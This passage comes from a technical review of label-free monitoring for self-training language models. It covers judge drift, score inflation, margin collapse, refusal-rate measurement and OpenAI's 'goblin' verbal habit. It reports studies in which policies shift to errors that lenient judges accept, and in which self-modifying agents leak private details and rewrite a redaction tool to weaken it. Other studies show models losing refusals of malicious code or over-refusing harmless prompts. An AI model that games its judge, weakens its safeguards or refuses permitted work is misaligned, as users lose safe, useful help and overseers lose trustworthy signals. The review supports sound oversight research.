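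The limit applies to every judge, so staying within it is not evidence about judges. The finding is how close the low-accuracy runs came to it. Where the policy was usually right, the judge's approval rate stayed close to the true accuracy overall, and on TruthfulQA it was slightly lower. But in the third row, which comes from a single run, the judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers it saw. This had little effect on the average only because there were few wrong answers. The verdict rate in such a run would be about 92 per cent, so it could rise by at most eight points, and an alarm that requires a ten-point increase could never sound.

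Loops are most exposed to this failure when they work on problems that the policy usually gets wrong. Difficulty ratings are a poor guide to which problems those are. On the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning on was right 64 per cent of the time before self-training, and the gap was only 8.6 points. The judge's initial strictness also matters. A Llama model that initially accepted 13 per cent of its own wrong answers drifted less than the Qwen models. Zhou ranks settings by risk before training begins by multiplying the initial false-positive rate by the initial error rate, which requires a labelled sample.

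Jin and colleagues also found lenient judges. The models they tested accepted, on average, 71 per cent of wrong answers across five sets of medical questions. The researchers also fed each verdict back to the model as advice for five turns, without any training. Depending on the dataset, 67 to 96 per cent of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted, and the model corrected fewer than 6 per cent.

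Choosing among answers can also inflate the verdict rate, even without training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and kept the one its judge rated highest. Compared with picking a program at random, this widened the gap between the judge's approval rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 points, while the pass rate itself only rose from 27 to 29 per cent. Self-rewarding loops such as Yuan and colleagues' select in the same way when they pick the preferred answer in each pair. A team should therefore compute the verdict rate over everything the policy writes, because the rate over selected answers alone would be high from the first day.

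The alarm performed best in a repetition with Gemma, a model family from Google, in which Zhou trained a 12-billion-parameter model five times with different seeds. In three of the runs, the verdict rate rose by 16 to 21 points and the false-positive rate rose from 54 per cent to between 75 and 82. In the other two, neither rate rose. A rising verdict rate therefore identified every bad run with no false alarms. However, accuracy did not change noticeably in any of the five runs, so the experiment could not test whether the alarm would also go off when training improves the model.

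The length of the answers is inconclusive. In the three bad Gemma runs, answers grew longer and far more of them hit the length limit. In the Qwen runs, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average after training than before.

### Judges whose verdicts moved

A verdict rate can also change because the judge has changed. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) gives an early example from a self-rewarding loop. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote answers and graded them out of five, as in Yuan and colleagues' method. It also acted as a *meta-judge*, comparing two of its own gradings of the same answer and choosing the better one. In the first two of four rounds, DPO trained the model on these choices as well as on the answers, to improve its grading along with its writing.

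To see how the grading had changed, the researchers had each version of the judge score answers from the original, untrained model. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds of training. The same model had written the answers each time, so the change must have come from the judge. The cause was probably the meta-judge's growing preference for higher scores. When two gradings gave different scores, the first meta-judge chose the higher score in 63 per cent of cases. After one round of training it did so in 98 per cent, so nearly every training pair trained the judge to give higher marks. When the scores were equal, the share of cases in which it chose the grading it read first rose from 48 to 88 per cent, even though the researchers had shown each pair in both orders and weighted the results to offset the effect of order.

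An alarm on the average score would have stopped this run, though it is doubtful that the run should have been stopped. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a GPT-4 model compares answers, rose from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent over the four rounds. The judge's ranking did not get worse overall either. On pairs of answers that GPT-4 had ranked, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 was 56.0 per cent before any training and 57.4 per cent at the end. On pairs of the answers the judge itself ranked highest and lowest, agreement rose from 55.8 to 64.5 per cent. DPO, like GRPO, is unaffected when the judge raises every answer's score equally. Training suffers when scores bunch near the maximum and the judge can no longer separate good answers from better ones. The researchers report that this had begun to happen, and that the meta-judge's bias limited further progress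 in the third round.

A judge can also pick up biases during training that isn't meant to teach it to grade. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah, 2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through ordinary post-training and had each version compare pairs of short stories. The later versions were more swayed by the stories' length and the order in which they were presented.

The next case had no training loop. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used a language model judge with web search to check 31,980 citations that other models had written and a database lookup had not confirmed. The records are undated, but their order in the output file shows two changes in the judge's behaviour.

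| Period | Citations | "Real" | "Fabricated" | "Unverifiable" | Judged without any checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16,500 | 46.4% | 36.9% | 16.7% | 1.6% |
| Second | 7,500 | 37.1% | 49.1% | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| Third | 7,980 | 43.2% | 49.8% | 7.1% | 1.1% |

The mix of models, subjects and question types was nearly the same throughout, with no period differing from the whole by more than 1.3 percentage points. In the second period, the judge skipped its searches more often, and verdicts of "fabricated" rose by 12 percentage points. In the third, it searched as often as it had at the start, but those verdicts stayed at the higher level. Naboulsi could not establish what had changed.

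With three possible verdicts, it matters which rate is monitored. The share of "real" verdicts fell by nine points and then recovered most of the loss, but the share of "fabricated" verdicts showed no recovery. Someone watching only the "real" share would have had reason to think the trouble had largely passed.

Matching the mix of citations makes a changed judge the likely explanation, but the three periods still covered different citations. Naboulsi therefore took 500 citations, half from each of the first two periods, and had the judge rule on them again with exactly the same prompts. Of the 421 it had originally called real or fabricated, only nine switched from one verdict to the other. Most changes were in citations it had originally left undecided. In the sample from the first period, 29 of these became "fabricated", while only three went from "fabricated" to undecided. The judge had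 apparently become more likely to rule on doubtful cases, which is a different fault from mistaking real citations for fabricated ones. The overall percentages could not have distinguished the two faults.

### Re-scoring a frozen set of answers

Naboulsi repeated the judgements afterwards, but a team can repeat them throughout a run by having the current judge re-score a saved set of old answers at regular intervals. This is the label-free part of Chen and Pan's test. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proves for a monitor of a product in use that only a change in the judge can cause a lasting shift in those scores.

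Li tested the idea on streams of 1,200 answers in which the judge changed after the first 300. One test replaced a Gemini model with a newer version that gave scores at most 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 saved answers, and one of them re-scored after every fifth new answer, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs, typically about 500 answers later. With 50 saved answers and a quarter as many re-scorings, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the larger set-up detected it in 50 of 60 runs.

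The saved answers in this test had human ratings, but detecting a change doesn't require them. Li tracks the average difference between the judge's scores and the human ratings and compares it with its starting value. The human ratings are the same both times, so they cancel out. The team does need them to tell whether the new judge is closer to human opinion or further from it.

Li also ran a second monitor on the new answers. If the two alarms come close enough together, Li's rule attributes them to a change in the judge, because an alarm based on a changed judge cannot show whether the answers have changed. After a switch to a stricter grading prompt, the rule correctly identified a changed judge in 110 of 120 runs. But in half of those runs the answers had also got worse, and the rule cannot report both changes, so finding a changed judge does not rule out a worse policy.

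The judge's instructions need to stay fixed, along with the answers it grades. Zhou had a Llama model grade the same programs under a strict prompt and a balanced one. With the strict prompt, it accepted 10 per cent of the correct programs and none of the wrong ones. With the balanced prompt, it accepted 97 per cent of the correct programs and 92 per cent of the wrong ones. About 30 per cent of the programs were correct, so the change of wording alone would have raised the verdict rate from roughly 3 to 94 per cent.

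The result also depends on which answers the team saves and how it summarises their scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) scored a fixed collection of machine-learning research proposals with older and newer versions of three judges. On 48 specially chosen proposals, Gemma 4 looked clearly stricter than Gemma 3, by 0.30 standard deviations. On 220 others, the shift was only 0.11, which could have been chance. Gemma 4 was much harsher on weak proposals in this larger set and more generous to strong ones, and these two large shifts offset each other in the average.

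A newer version of Mistral Small gave 93 per cent of proposals the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and its average score was only moderately more lenient. A team that compared only average scores would have missed that the model had practically stopped distinguishing between proposals.

Even a perfect frozen set would have missed much of what went wrong in Zhou's experiment. On a sample of 128 test questions, Zhou had the original judge grade the policy's wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65 per cent of the earlier ones and 89 per cent of the later ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 44 and 93 per cent. The number of wrong answers had hardly changed, but the policy had shifted to mistakes that the judge was more likely to accept. Because the judge's weights were unchanged, re-scoring the old answers would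 have produced the same scores, as it did with Chen and Pan's frozen judge.

A saved copy of the original judge lets a team go one step further. If the copy grades a sample of the new answers, the change in the verdict rate splits into two parts:

- the current judge's rate on new answers minus the original judge's rate on new answers, which is the effect of the changed judge;
- the original judge's rate on new answers minus its rate on old answers, which is the effect of the changed answers.

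Neither part requires labels, and computing them takes one more grading of the sample. If the judge is fixed, the first part is zero and the whole rise comes from changes in the answers. The original identity then applies to the second part and is just as ambiguous, because the original judge would also approve more answers if the policy had become better at mathematics.

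## Preference margins and the spread of scores

Adding a point to every answer's score doesn't affect DPO or GRPO, so a team also needs to measure the differences in score between answers to the same prompt. It can use the preference margin for pairs of answers and the spread of scores for groups.

### Two ways to measure a margin

The judge's margin is the difference between the scores it gives to the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻:

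judge's margin = s(y⁺) − s(y⁻).

The policy's margin is the quantity m in the DPO loss. Its terms can be rearranged as

m = [log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)] − [log π_ref(y⁺) − log π_ref(y⁻)].

It measures how much more strongly the policy favours y⁺ over y⁻ than the reference model does. A team can compute both margins without labels and needs labels only to check whether y⁺ is really the better answer.

The policy's margin depends heavily on which model is the reference. In the earlier example of a majority vote on 47 + 38, each full update with β = 1 multiplied the ratio between the probabilities of 75 and 85 by e, which adds 1 to m. After four rounds, m is 4 if the reference is the original model. If the reference is always the previous round's model, m goes from 0 to 1 in every round and shows no trend.

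Self-rewarding loops usually pair the best-scoring answer with the worst, so the judge's margin is positive by construction. Even if the scores were pure noise from a normal distribution, the best of four answers would outscore the worst by about 2.1 standard deviations on average, and the best of seven by about 2.7. A large margin is therefore no evidence that the judge can recognise quality, and margins are comparable between rounds only if the number of candidates stays the same.

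### When the two answers become alike

A shrinking margin can mean that the preferred and rejected answers have become nearly the same. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured this in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model over four self-rewarding rounds. An outside model, GPT-4o-mini, scored both answers in each pair. The gap between the scores shrank by a factor of nine, while the model's internal representations of the two answers grew more similar. The researchers attribute this to training improving the model's worst answers along with its best and reducing the variety of what it writes.

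They also explain why this should weaken training. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

−β · [1 − σ(β·m)] · [∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)].

Each ∇log π term is the direction in which to change the weights to make that answer more probable. If the two answers are close paraphrases, the directions are nearly the same and their difference is close to zero. The paper proves that the size of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the two answers' internal representations. The proof assumes that every answer corresponds to exactly one representation and that the gradient varies smoothly with that representation, which is an idealisation for text. The factor 1 − σ(β·m) lies between 0 and 1, so multiplying by it can't make the difference larger.

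The paper also treats a policy margin m near zero as a symptom of the fading signal. A near-zero margin would be a poor alarm, because m is exactly zero at the start of every round that uses the current model as the reference, whether or not the loop is healthy.

Even the ninefold drop would have been a questionable reason to stop. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 11.0 per cent after the first round to 19.7 per cent after the fourth, although two other benchmarks slipped slightly in the last round. The shrinking gap meant that there was less left to learn from each pair, not that the policy was getting worse. The gap was also computed from an outside scorer's scores, which measuring the similarity between representations does not require. A team relying on the loop's own judge might have seen a different trend.

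The proposed remedy takes the rejected answer from the original model whenever that model's worst answer scores lower than the current model's worst. It also trains a temporary, more advanced model to supply better preferred answers. After two rounds, with a similar amount of computation, the win rate reached 29.4 per cent. But the margin is now often the gap between answers from a new model and an old one, so it can stay wide even if the current model's answers are all alike.

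### When the preference becomes too certain

Margins can also grow too wide. Suppose a judge says that y⁺ is better with probability p, and developers train a preference model to reproduce that probability. The loss is lowest when the preference model's scores differ by

log[p / (1 − p)].

A preference probability of p corresponds to a score difference of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.41 for p = 0.6, 1.39 for p = 0.8 and 4.6 for p = 0.99. For p = 1 no finite difference is large enough, so training keeps widening it.

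Bai and colleagues met this problem in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Their feedback model read two answers and chose the less harmful one, and its probabilities became the targets for a preference model. When it chose without reasoning first, the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and using them unchanged worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. When it reasoned step by step, the reasoning usually named a winner before the final choice, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Restricting them to 20 to 80 per cent helped slightly and 40 to 60 per cent helped more, so the researchers used the narrower range for their main results. Without a limit, the trained policy gave more extreme responses. The researchers based this comparison on their impression of the responses and gave no measurements.

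If the judge's probabilities are restricted to between 40 and 60 per cent, the target for the score difference cannot exceed 0.41. This limits the damage from a mistaken preference, but a wrong label at 60 per cent still favours the wrong answer. Most of the restricted labels will be at 40 or 60 per cent, so anyone who monitors only those labels cannot tell how confident the judge was. A team should therefore record the probabilities before restricting them.

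Even then, a rise in confidence may not indicate drift. A judge should also become more certain as it learns to tell good answers from bad ones, and the policy's margin widens in any DPO run that fits its training pairs.

### When a group's scores stop differing

The table shows how GRPO's division by the standard deviation rescales the scores of eight answers to one prompt at three stages of an invented run. Each answer is scored from 0 to 10. Developers usually add a tiny constant to the divisor so that it is never zero.

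| Stage | Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1.87 | −1.60, −1.07, −0.53, 0, 0, 0.53, 1.07, 1.60 |
| Crowded | 8.97, 8.98, 8.99, 9.00, 9.00, 9.01, 9.02, 9.03 | 0.0187 | −1.60, −1.07, −0.53, 0, 0, 0.53, 1.07, 1.60 |
| Tied | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0 | 0 for every answer |

*ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward contributes nothing to the gradient for the tied group, leaving only the KL penalty if the run uses one.

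The crowded group is more dangerous. Its spread is a hundredth of the early group's, yet the advantages are the same. If the judge's scores vary by 0.02 when it grades the same answer twice, the crowded group's ranking is largely chance, but training gives it as much weight as the early group's. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) points out that dividing by the spread keeps the sign of every advantage but gives extra weight to groups with little spread. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, left out this division when they trained models on judges' scores. Doing so here would reduce the crowded group's largest advantage from 1.60 to 0.03.

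A popular statistic, used in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), is the share of groups whose standard deviation is below a threshold, typically one millionth. It works for rewards of 0 or 1, which often tie. But a judge's expected score, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, can take any value in its range, so exact ties are rare and the share could stay near zero while the differences between scores shrink to noise. A team would do better to compare the average spread within groups with how much the judge's scores vary when it re-scores the same answers, neither of which requires labels.

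He, Sun and colleagues found no spread in the scores of 28 to 45 per cent of groups, depending on the model. Across 245 set-ups, the share of such groups over the first 100 steps had a correlation of −0.785 with final accuracy. This is encouraging for a statistic that needs no extra computation, but the set-ups differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, so part of the correlation may reflect that small models do badly on hard problems. The rewards also came from checking answers against known solutions, so the experiments did not test whether the statistic can detect a judge going wrong.

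With a checker, a team can tell whether a group is tied because every answer is right or because every answer is wrong. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, every answer was wrong in 25 per cent of groups and right in 15 per cent. If a judge replaces the checker and accepts every answer in a group, those answers may still all be wrong.

Ties become common as approval rises. If the judge accepts each answer independently with a probability of 72 per cent, it accepts all eight answers in about 7 per cent of groups. At 94 per cent, it does so in 61 per cent. The approval rates before and after training in Zhou's experiment were close to 72 and 94 per cent, although it used DPO. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), which concerns models that operate phone apps, also reports the most severe loss of spread in groups whose average reward was close to the maximum.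 The crowding of scores in Meta-Rewarding fits this pattern.

When developers combine a judge's score with the result of running a program, the combined reward can hide the judge's failure to distinguish between answers. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that if the judge gives every answer in a group the same score, the expected reward ranks the answers exactly as the program's success rate does. The combined reward still varies, so its spread looks normal even though the judge no longer affects the ranking. Developers therefore need to measure each part of the reward separately.

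### Clear preferences for the wrong answer

The most serious limitation of a margin is that its size doesn't reveal whether a judge is consistently wrong. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them close to the best available. In one test, an expression of doubt, "I'm not entirely sure", was added to some answers. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one stated without doubt. When only the right answer expressed doubt, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. Pairs built from such scores would reward confident wording.

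*Reels-RSI* (2026) gives an example from a loop that improves a program for making explainer videos. On one topic, the judge preferred the new version by three votes to none every time the researchers ran the comparison. The new version was shown second in all of those votes, and two other judges did not share the preference. Repeating the vote only reproduced the bias, but judging each pair in both orders exposes it without labels. That check would not expose the preference for confident wording, which favors the same answer in either order.

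### Do successive models rank answers the same way?

Another check is to compare two rankings of the same answers. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares the judge's scores with the policy's margin inside a single 7-billion-parameter Mistral model after each of three rounds. On new pairs, the two favoured different answers in 49.5, 50.3 and 52.5 per cent of cases, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

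The policy's margin and the current judge also disagreed on almost half of the pairs from the previous round's training. The margin on those pairs usually matches the label the policy was trained on, so the disagreement suggests that the current judge would reverse many of the previous judge's verdicts. Without ground-truth labels, nobody can tell which judge was right.

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compared how successive models ranked the same answers. In each round, a Llama 3 model wrote five answers per prompt. The current model and its predecessor each ranked the answers by how much more probable it found them than the original model did. The consistency rate is the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order, so unrelated rankings would score about 0.5.

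In ordinary self-rewarding, consistency rose from 0.39 to 0.46 between the first two rounds, while average accuracy on five question sets fell from 81.0 to 80.7 per cent. After three more rounds, accuracy had fallen to 68.6 per cent. The low consistency was a reasonable sign that the preference labels were unreliable, but its rise misleadingly suggested improvement. This trend is weak evidence because it rests on only two measurements.

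The CREAM method uses the consistency rate C to soften the labels. Its loss stops widening the policy's margin once σ(m) reaches C. This limit resembles the one in Constitutional AI, except that it is determined by the data. In the second round, consistency reached 0.92 and accuracy reached 83.4 per cent. Accuracy peaked in the third round and was still 82.7 per cent after the fifth, so the method prevented most of the decline.

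High consistency did not mean correct rankings, because successive models share most of what they have learned, including their mistakes. A policy that had stopped changing would score a perfect 1 even if its rankings were wrong. On pairs with known right answers, CREAM ranked more accurately than ordinary self-rewarding but never exceeded 70 per cent. Replacing the predecessor with an external reward model improved a Llama 2 model's results on four of the five question sets, and the stronger Llama 3 model's on only two. A predecessor is therefore a less useful check for a weak model, which has more errors to catch.

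## Refusal rates and counts of words or habits

Verdict rates and the judge's margins both come from the judge's scores. A team can also leave the judge out and count features of the policy's answers, such as refusals, length or uses of a particular word. These counts are easy to interpret as descriptions of behaviour, but they cover only the behaviour somebody chose to count.

### Measuring a refusal rate

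The *refusal rate* is the share of a fixed set of prompts that the policy declines to answer. The team runs each checkpoint on these prompts, and a classifier sorts the answers into refusals and attempts. The set must stay fixed because more dangerous prompts would raise the rate even if the model hadn't changed. Someone has to decide beforehand which prompts deserve a refusal, but the team can then test every new checkpoint without further labels.

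The simplest refusal classifier searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, tested a list of 31 phrases against human annotators' verdicts on 200 answers from 32 models. The list was right 93 per cent of the time when it flagged a refusal, but it found only 53 of the 94 refusals. Most of the refusals it missed were worded indirectly. A language model fine-tuned to recognise refusals agreed with the annotators on 90 per cent of answers, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

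Phrase matching can do better on other answers. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90 per cent of answers, compared with 96.3 per cent for WildGuard, a trained classifier. Some of the remaining disagreements were over answers that partly complied, and the human annotators disagreed about those too.

A classifier that always misses the same share of refusals can still show a trend. The trend can mislead if that share changes because training alters how the policy words its refusals. Suppose a policy refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts throughout a run, using a stock phrase in 85 of those refusals at first and in 50 later. Phrase matching would show the refusal rate falling from 85 to 50 per cent, although the actual rate stayed at 90 per cent.

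The classifier can also fail, so a sudden jump in refusals may come from the measuring software. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research prompts, counted unresponsive answers as refusals in its main test. It left them out of a follow-up, where failures of the judging models would have inflated the count for several developers' models.

### Separate counts for harmful and harmless prompts

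Refusing fewer harmful prompts or more harmless ones is a sign that a model has gotten worse. Instead of refusal rates, many researchers report a *safe rate*, the share of answers that a safety classifier labels harmless. A model that refused everything would have a perfect safe rate. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that such a classifier can't detect over-refusal, because it correctly labels needless refusals as safe.

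*Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own refusals of harmful political prompts. After four passes through the data, the average share of unsafe answers on a broader set of harmful prompts had fallen from 26.3 to 0.1 per cent. But the model also refused 74 per cent of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in XSTest, up from 2 per cent. A team that tracked only unsafe answers would have missed this increase.

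Commercial models show smaller versions of the same trade-off. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more often. Averaging the two counts would make such changes harder to detect, since opposite changes can cancel.

Over-refusal can begin early in training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as it was trained on examples of refusals to toxic prompts. In the early and middle phases, its probability of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10 per cent. The test set should therefore include everyday requests as well as harmless prompts with alarming wording. Measuring the probability of refusal is also more sensitive than sampling one answer per prompt and counting refusals, because the probability can rise well before refusal becomes the most likely answer.

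If refusals rise in a loop with a judge, the cause may be the judge's instructions. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that changes to grading instructions can pass benchmark checks and still shift the behaviour of a model trained on the resulting verdicts. Such a shift could include refusing too much.

### How small a change the count can detect

Refusal tests are often too small to support the conclusions people draw from them. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers for three rounds and measured refusals with ten harmful prompts. The refusal rate fell by 10 points, a difference of one prompt.

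They then wrote 50 harmful prompts, drew four answers to each and ran the test three times on the same saved checkpoints. For a model trained on its own majority answers, the measured changes in the refusal rate were −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The second result was statistically significant by itself, and a team that ran the test only once might have published it. The differences between runs came entirely from sampling.

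Xu and colleagues calculate that 50 prompts are enough to detect a change of about 11 points in four out of five attempts. Drawing more answers to the same prompts adds little, because answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, detecting a change of 5 points takes about 240 prompts, and a change of 2 points takes about 1,500. Running that many prompts takes little compute. Most of the work is writing and sorting them, which a team has to do only once.

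### Self-training and the loss of refusals

The clearest evidence that refusals can disappear during self-training comes from a loop without a judge. In Absolute-Zero, a single model writes programming problems and solves them. A Python interpreter runs the programs, and the results determine the reward. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training. The safe rates come from three sets of harmful requests. The last column gives the refusal rate on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code.

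| Model | HarmBench, safe | HEx-PHI, safe | SALAD-Bench, safe | RedCode-Gen, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| 14B base | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| 7B coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| 14B coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

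All fourteen comparisons showed a fall, though the smallest, 2.7 points on HEx-PHI's 300 prompts, could be noise. The smaller coder model went from refusing 50 requests for malicious code to refusing one, but its safe rate on HarmBench fell by only 7 points. The two tests use different prompts, but the gap may also be partly because a clumsy or irrelevant answer can count as safe without being a refusal.

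Meanwhile, the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 54.0 to 72.6 per cent. Since the interpreter rewarded programs for running correctly, a flawless verdict rate would have shown only this improvement. A falling refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that the judge is biased, because training on accurate grades can also lower it as a side effect.

Shao and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data of the 7-billion-parameter coder model and found ordinary programming tasks and nothing openly harmful. They then fine-tuned the original model on the correctly solved problems, without reinforcement learning. Its safe rate fell to 52.3 per cent, lower than the 63.5 per cent after the original loop.

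They suspect that the pressure to improve at the task wears away the model's safety training, and they describe the experiment as preliminary. Both versions trained on programming alone, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of that pressure from that of such narrow data. The result is still useful for monitoring, because screening the training data for harmful content would have found nothing, while a fixed set of harmful prompts revealed the damage.

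The decline was also gradual. Shao and colleagues repeated the training on two of the models for 200 steps, measured the HarmBench safe rate every ten steps, and found that it drifted downwards over the run. Regular testing could therefore have caught the decline before the end. Further training on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers only partly restored the smaller base model's rate, raising it from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, compared with 64.0 originally.

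### Agents that change without training

A system can come to refuse less often even if its weights stay fixed. SE-Agent, a programming agent, saves strategies from past tasks and reads them before new ones. Shao and colleagues ran it with a 480-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ordinary software problems for three rounds. With the saved strategies in its prompt, the agent's refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent.

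The rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, and about a quarter of the requests led to neither a refusal nor a successful attack. The fall in refusals was a good warning but overstated the increase in usable malicious code. A team that tested the model without its notes would have seen no change, because the model itself was the same. Refusal tests need to cover the whole system, including its memory.

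*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of change in personal assistants that handle a fictional user's email, calendar and finances. The agents' weights stayed fixed. One version could rewrite only its instruction files, another only its memory procedures, and another only its tools and skills. Each could make these changes during a series of ordinary tasks. The researchers then ran safety tests with further changes switched off.

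The agents that had changed themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and the unchanged agents failed none. Changes to tools led to 134 failures, changes to instructions to 93 and changes to memory to 89, out of 240 tests each. The unchanged agents had no failures largely because Das and colleagues started with tests that the unchanged agent passed, then rewrote them to find cases that only the changed agent failed.

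A fairer comparison includes every version of the tests that the search tried. Over these 3,435 attempts, the changed agents failed 1,105 times (32 per cent) and the unchanged ones 833 times (24 per cent). This still suggests that self-modification made the agents less safe, but by a much smaller margin, which may be inflated because the search targeted failures in the changed agents.

A refusal count would have missed many of these failures, because the agents were mishandling legitimate requests rather than accepting harmful ones. Some agents disclosed private details to the wrong person or presented guesses as facts. One rewrote a tool that had removed sensitive information by default so that it did so only on request. Meanwhile, the share of tasks the agents completed rose from 35.7 to 47.2 per cent.

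### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

Refusals are an obvious thing to count, but models can also develop habits that nobody had planned to measure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors.

The first complaints came in November 2025 from users who said the model sounded overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked that the check include both words. "Goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52 per cent. These increases did not look especially alarming at the time, and OpenAI traced the cause only after a larger rise with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

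ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and the training reward meant to encourage that style favoured answers that mentioned creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Such mentions were thus about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others.

The habit also spread beyond that personality, as mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made creature words more common, some of the model's output became fine-tuning data, and training on that data made the words more common still. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found many examples of them in its fine-tuning data. This is a rare account of runaway drift in a commercial product.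 However, the evidence that training on recycled answers strengthened the habit is circumstantial, because OpenAI doesn't compare the model with one trained without them.

OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. Christoph Riedl, a computer science professor at Northeastern University, blames pressure to release models and limited capacity for testing (Northeastern University, 2026). But counting a word takes very little capacity, and OpenAI had the figures in November. A threshold set in advance might have prompted an earlier investigation, but nobody had a reason to set one for the word "goblin".

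### Why a count can move before the average score

A habit can spread a long way before it affects the average score. Suppose the judge adds a bonus b to every answer that contains a certain word, and the word has no other connection with the score. By the same reasoning as for majority votes, a full update multiplies the odds of that word by

e^(b/β).

If this factor is 1.5 and the word starts in 0.1 per cent of answers, it appears in about 0.8 per cent after five rounds, 5 per cent after ten and 30 per cent after fifteen. After five rounds the word is nearly eight times as common, but the bonus has raised the average score by less than a hundredth of b. The word count therefore gives a much clearer signal than the average score, provided the sample is large enough. At the start, a batch of 512 answers would have only about a 40 per cent chance of containing the word.

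OpenAI found the cause by comparing the rewards for answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", with help from Codex, its coding agent. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to answers with the creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. An unbiased reward would do so in about half. A team could also run this comparison during training.

This comparison needs no labels, and it can show that training is encouraging a habit before the habit has spread. It does not prove that the judge is wrong, because better answers to a mathematics problem may contain the word "therefore" more often, and the judge would then be right to score them higher.

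### Phrases, length and formatting

The same method works for stock phrases, opening compliments, headings and bullet points. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a pattern's incidence as

incidence = answers that contain the pattern / all answers.

They recommend reporting answer length alongside the share of answers that contain a pattern, because longer answers have more chances to contain any pattern. If a phrase has a 2 per cent chance of appearing in every 100 words, it appears in about 6 per cent of 300-word answers and 17 per cent of 900-word answers. A policy that only wrote more would therefore appear to have picked up the habit. Counting occurrences per thousand words avoids this problem, but it measures how often the phrase occurs rather than how many answers contain it, so one answer that repeats the phrase twenty times can raise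 the figure by itself.

Frequency alone doesn't show whether a phrase is out of place. Wu and colleagues therefore also propose measuring the share of answers that use the phrase where it is unwarranted. People have to read the answers to judge this, so the measure is not label-free. OpenAI had the same difficulty with the creatures its models mentioned. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the habit, but most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

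Length is even easier to track, and Xu and colleagues' experiments show that it is useful but ambiguous. They trained a model with rewards from its own majority vote, and in all three runs it collapsed into endless repetition. Between two rounds of one run, the average share of answers that agreed with the majority rose from 78 to 86 per cent, which looked healthy, but the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47 to 96 per cent. Counting cut-off answers would have revealed the collapse when the agreement rate did not.

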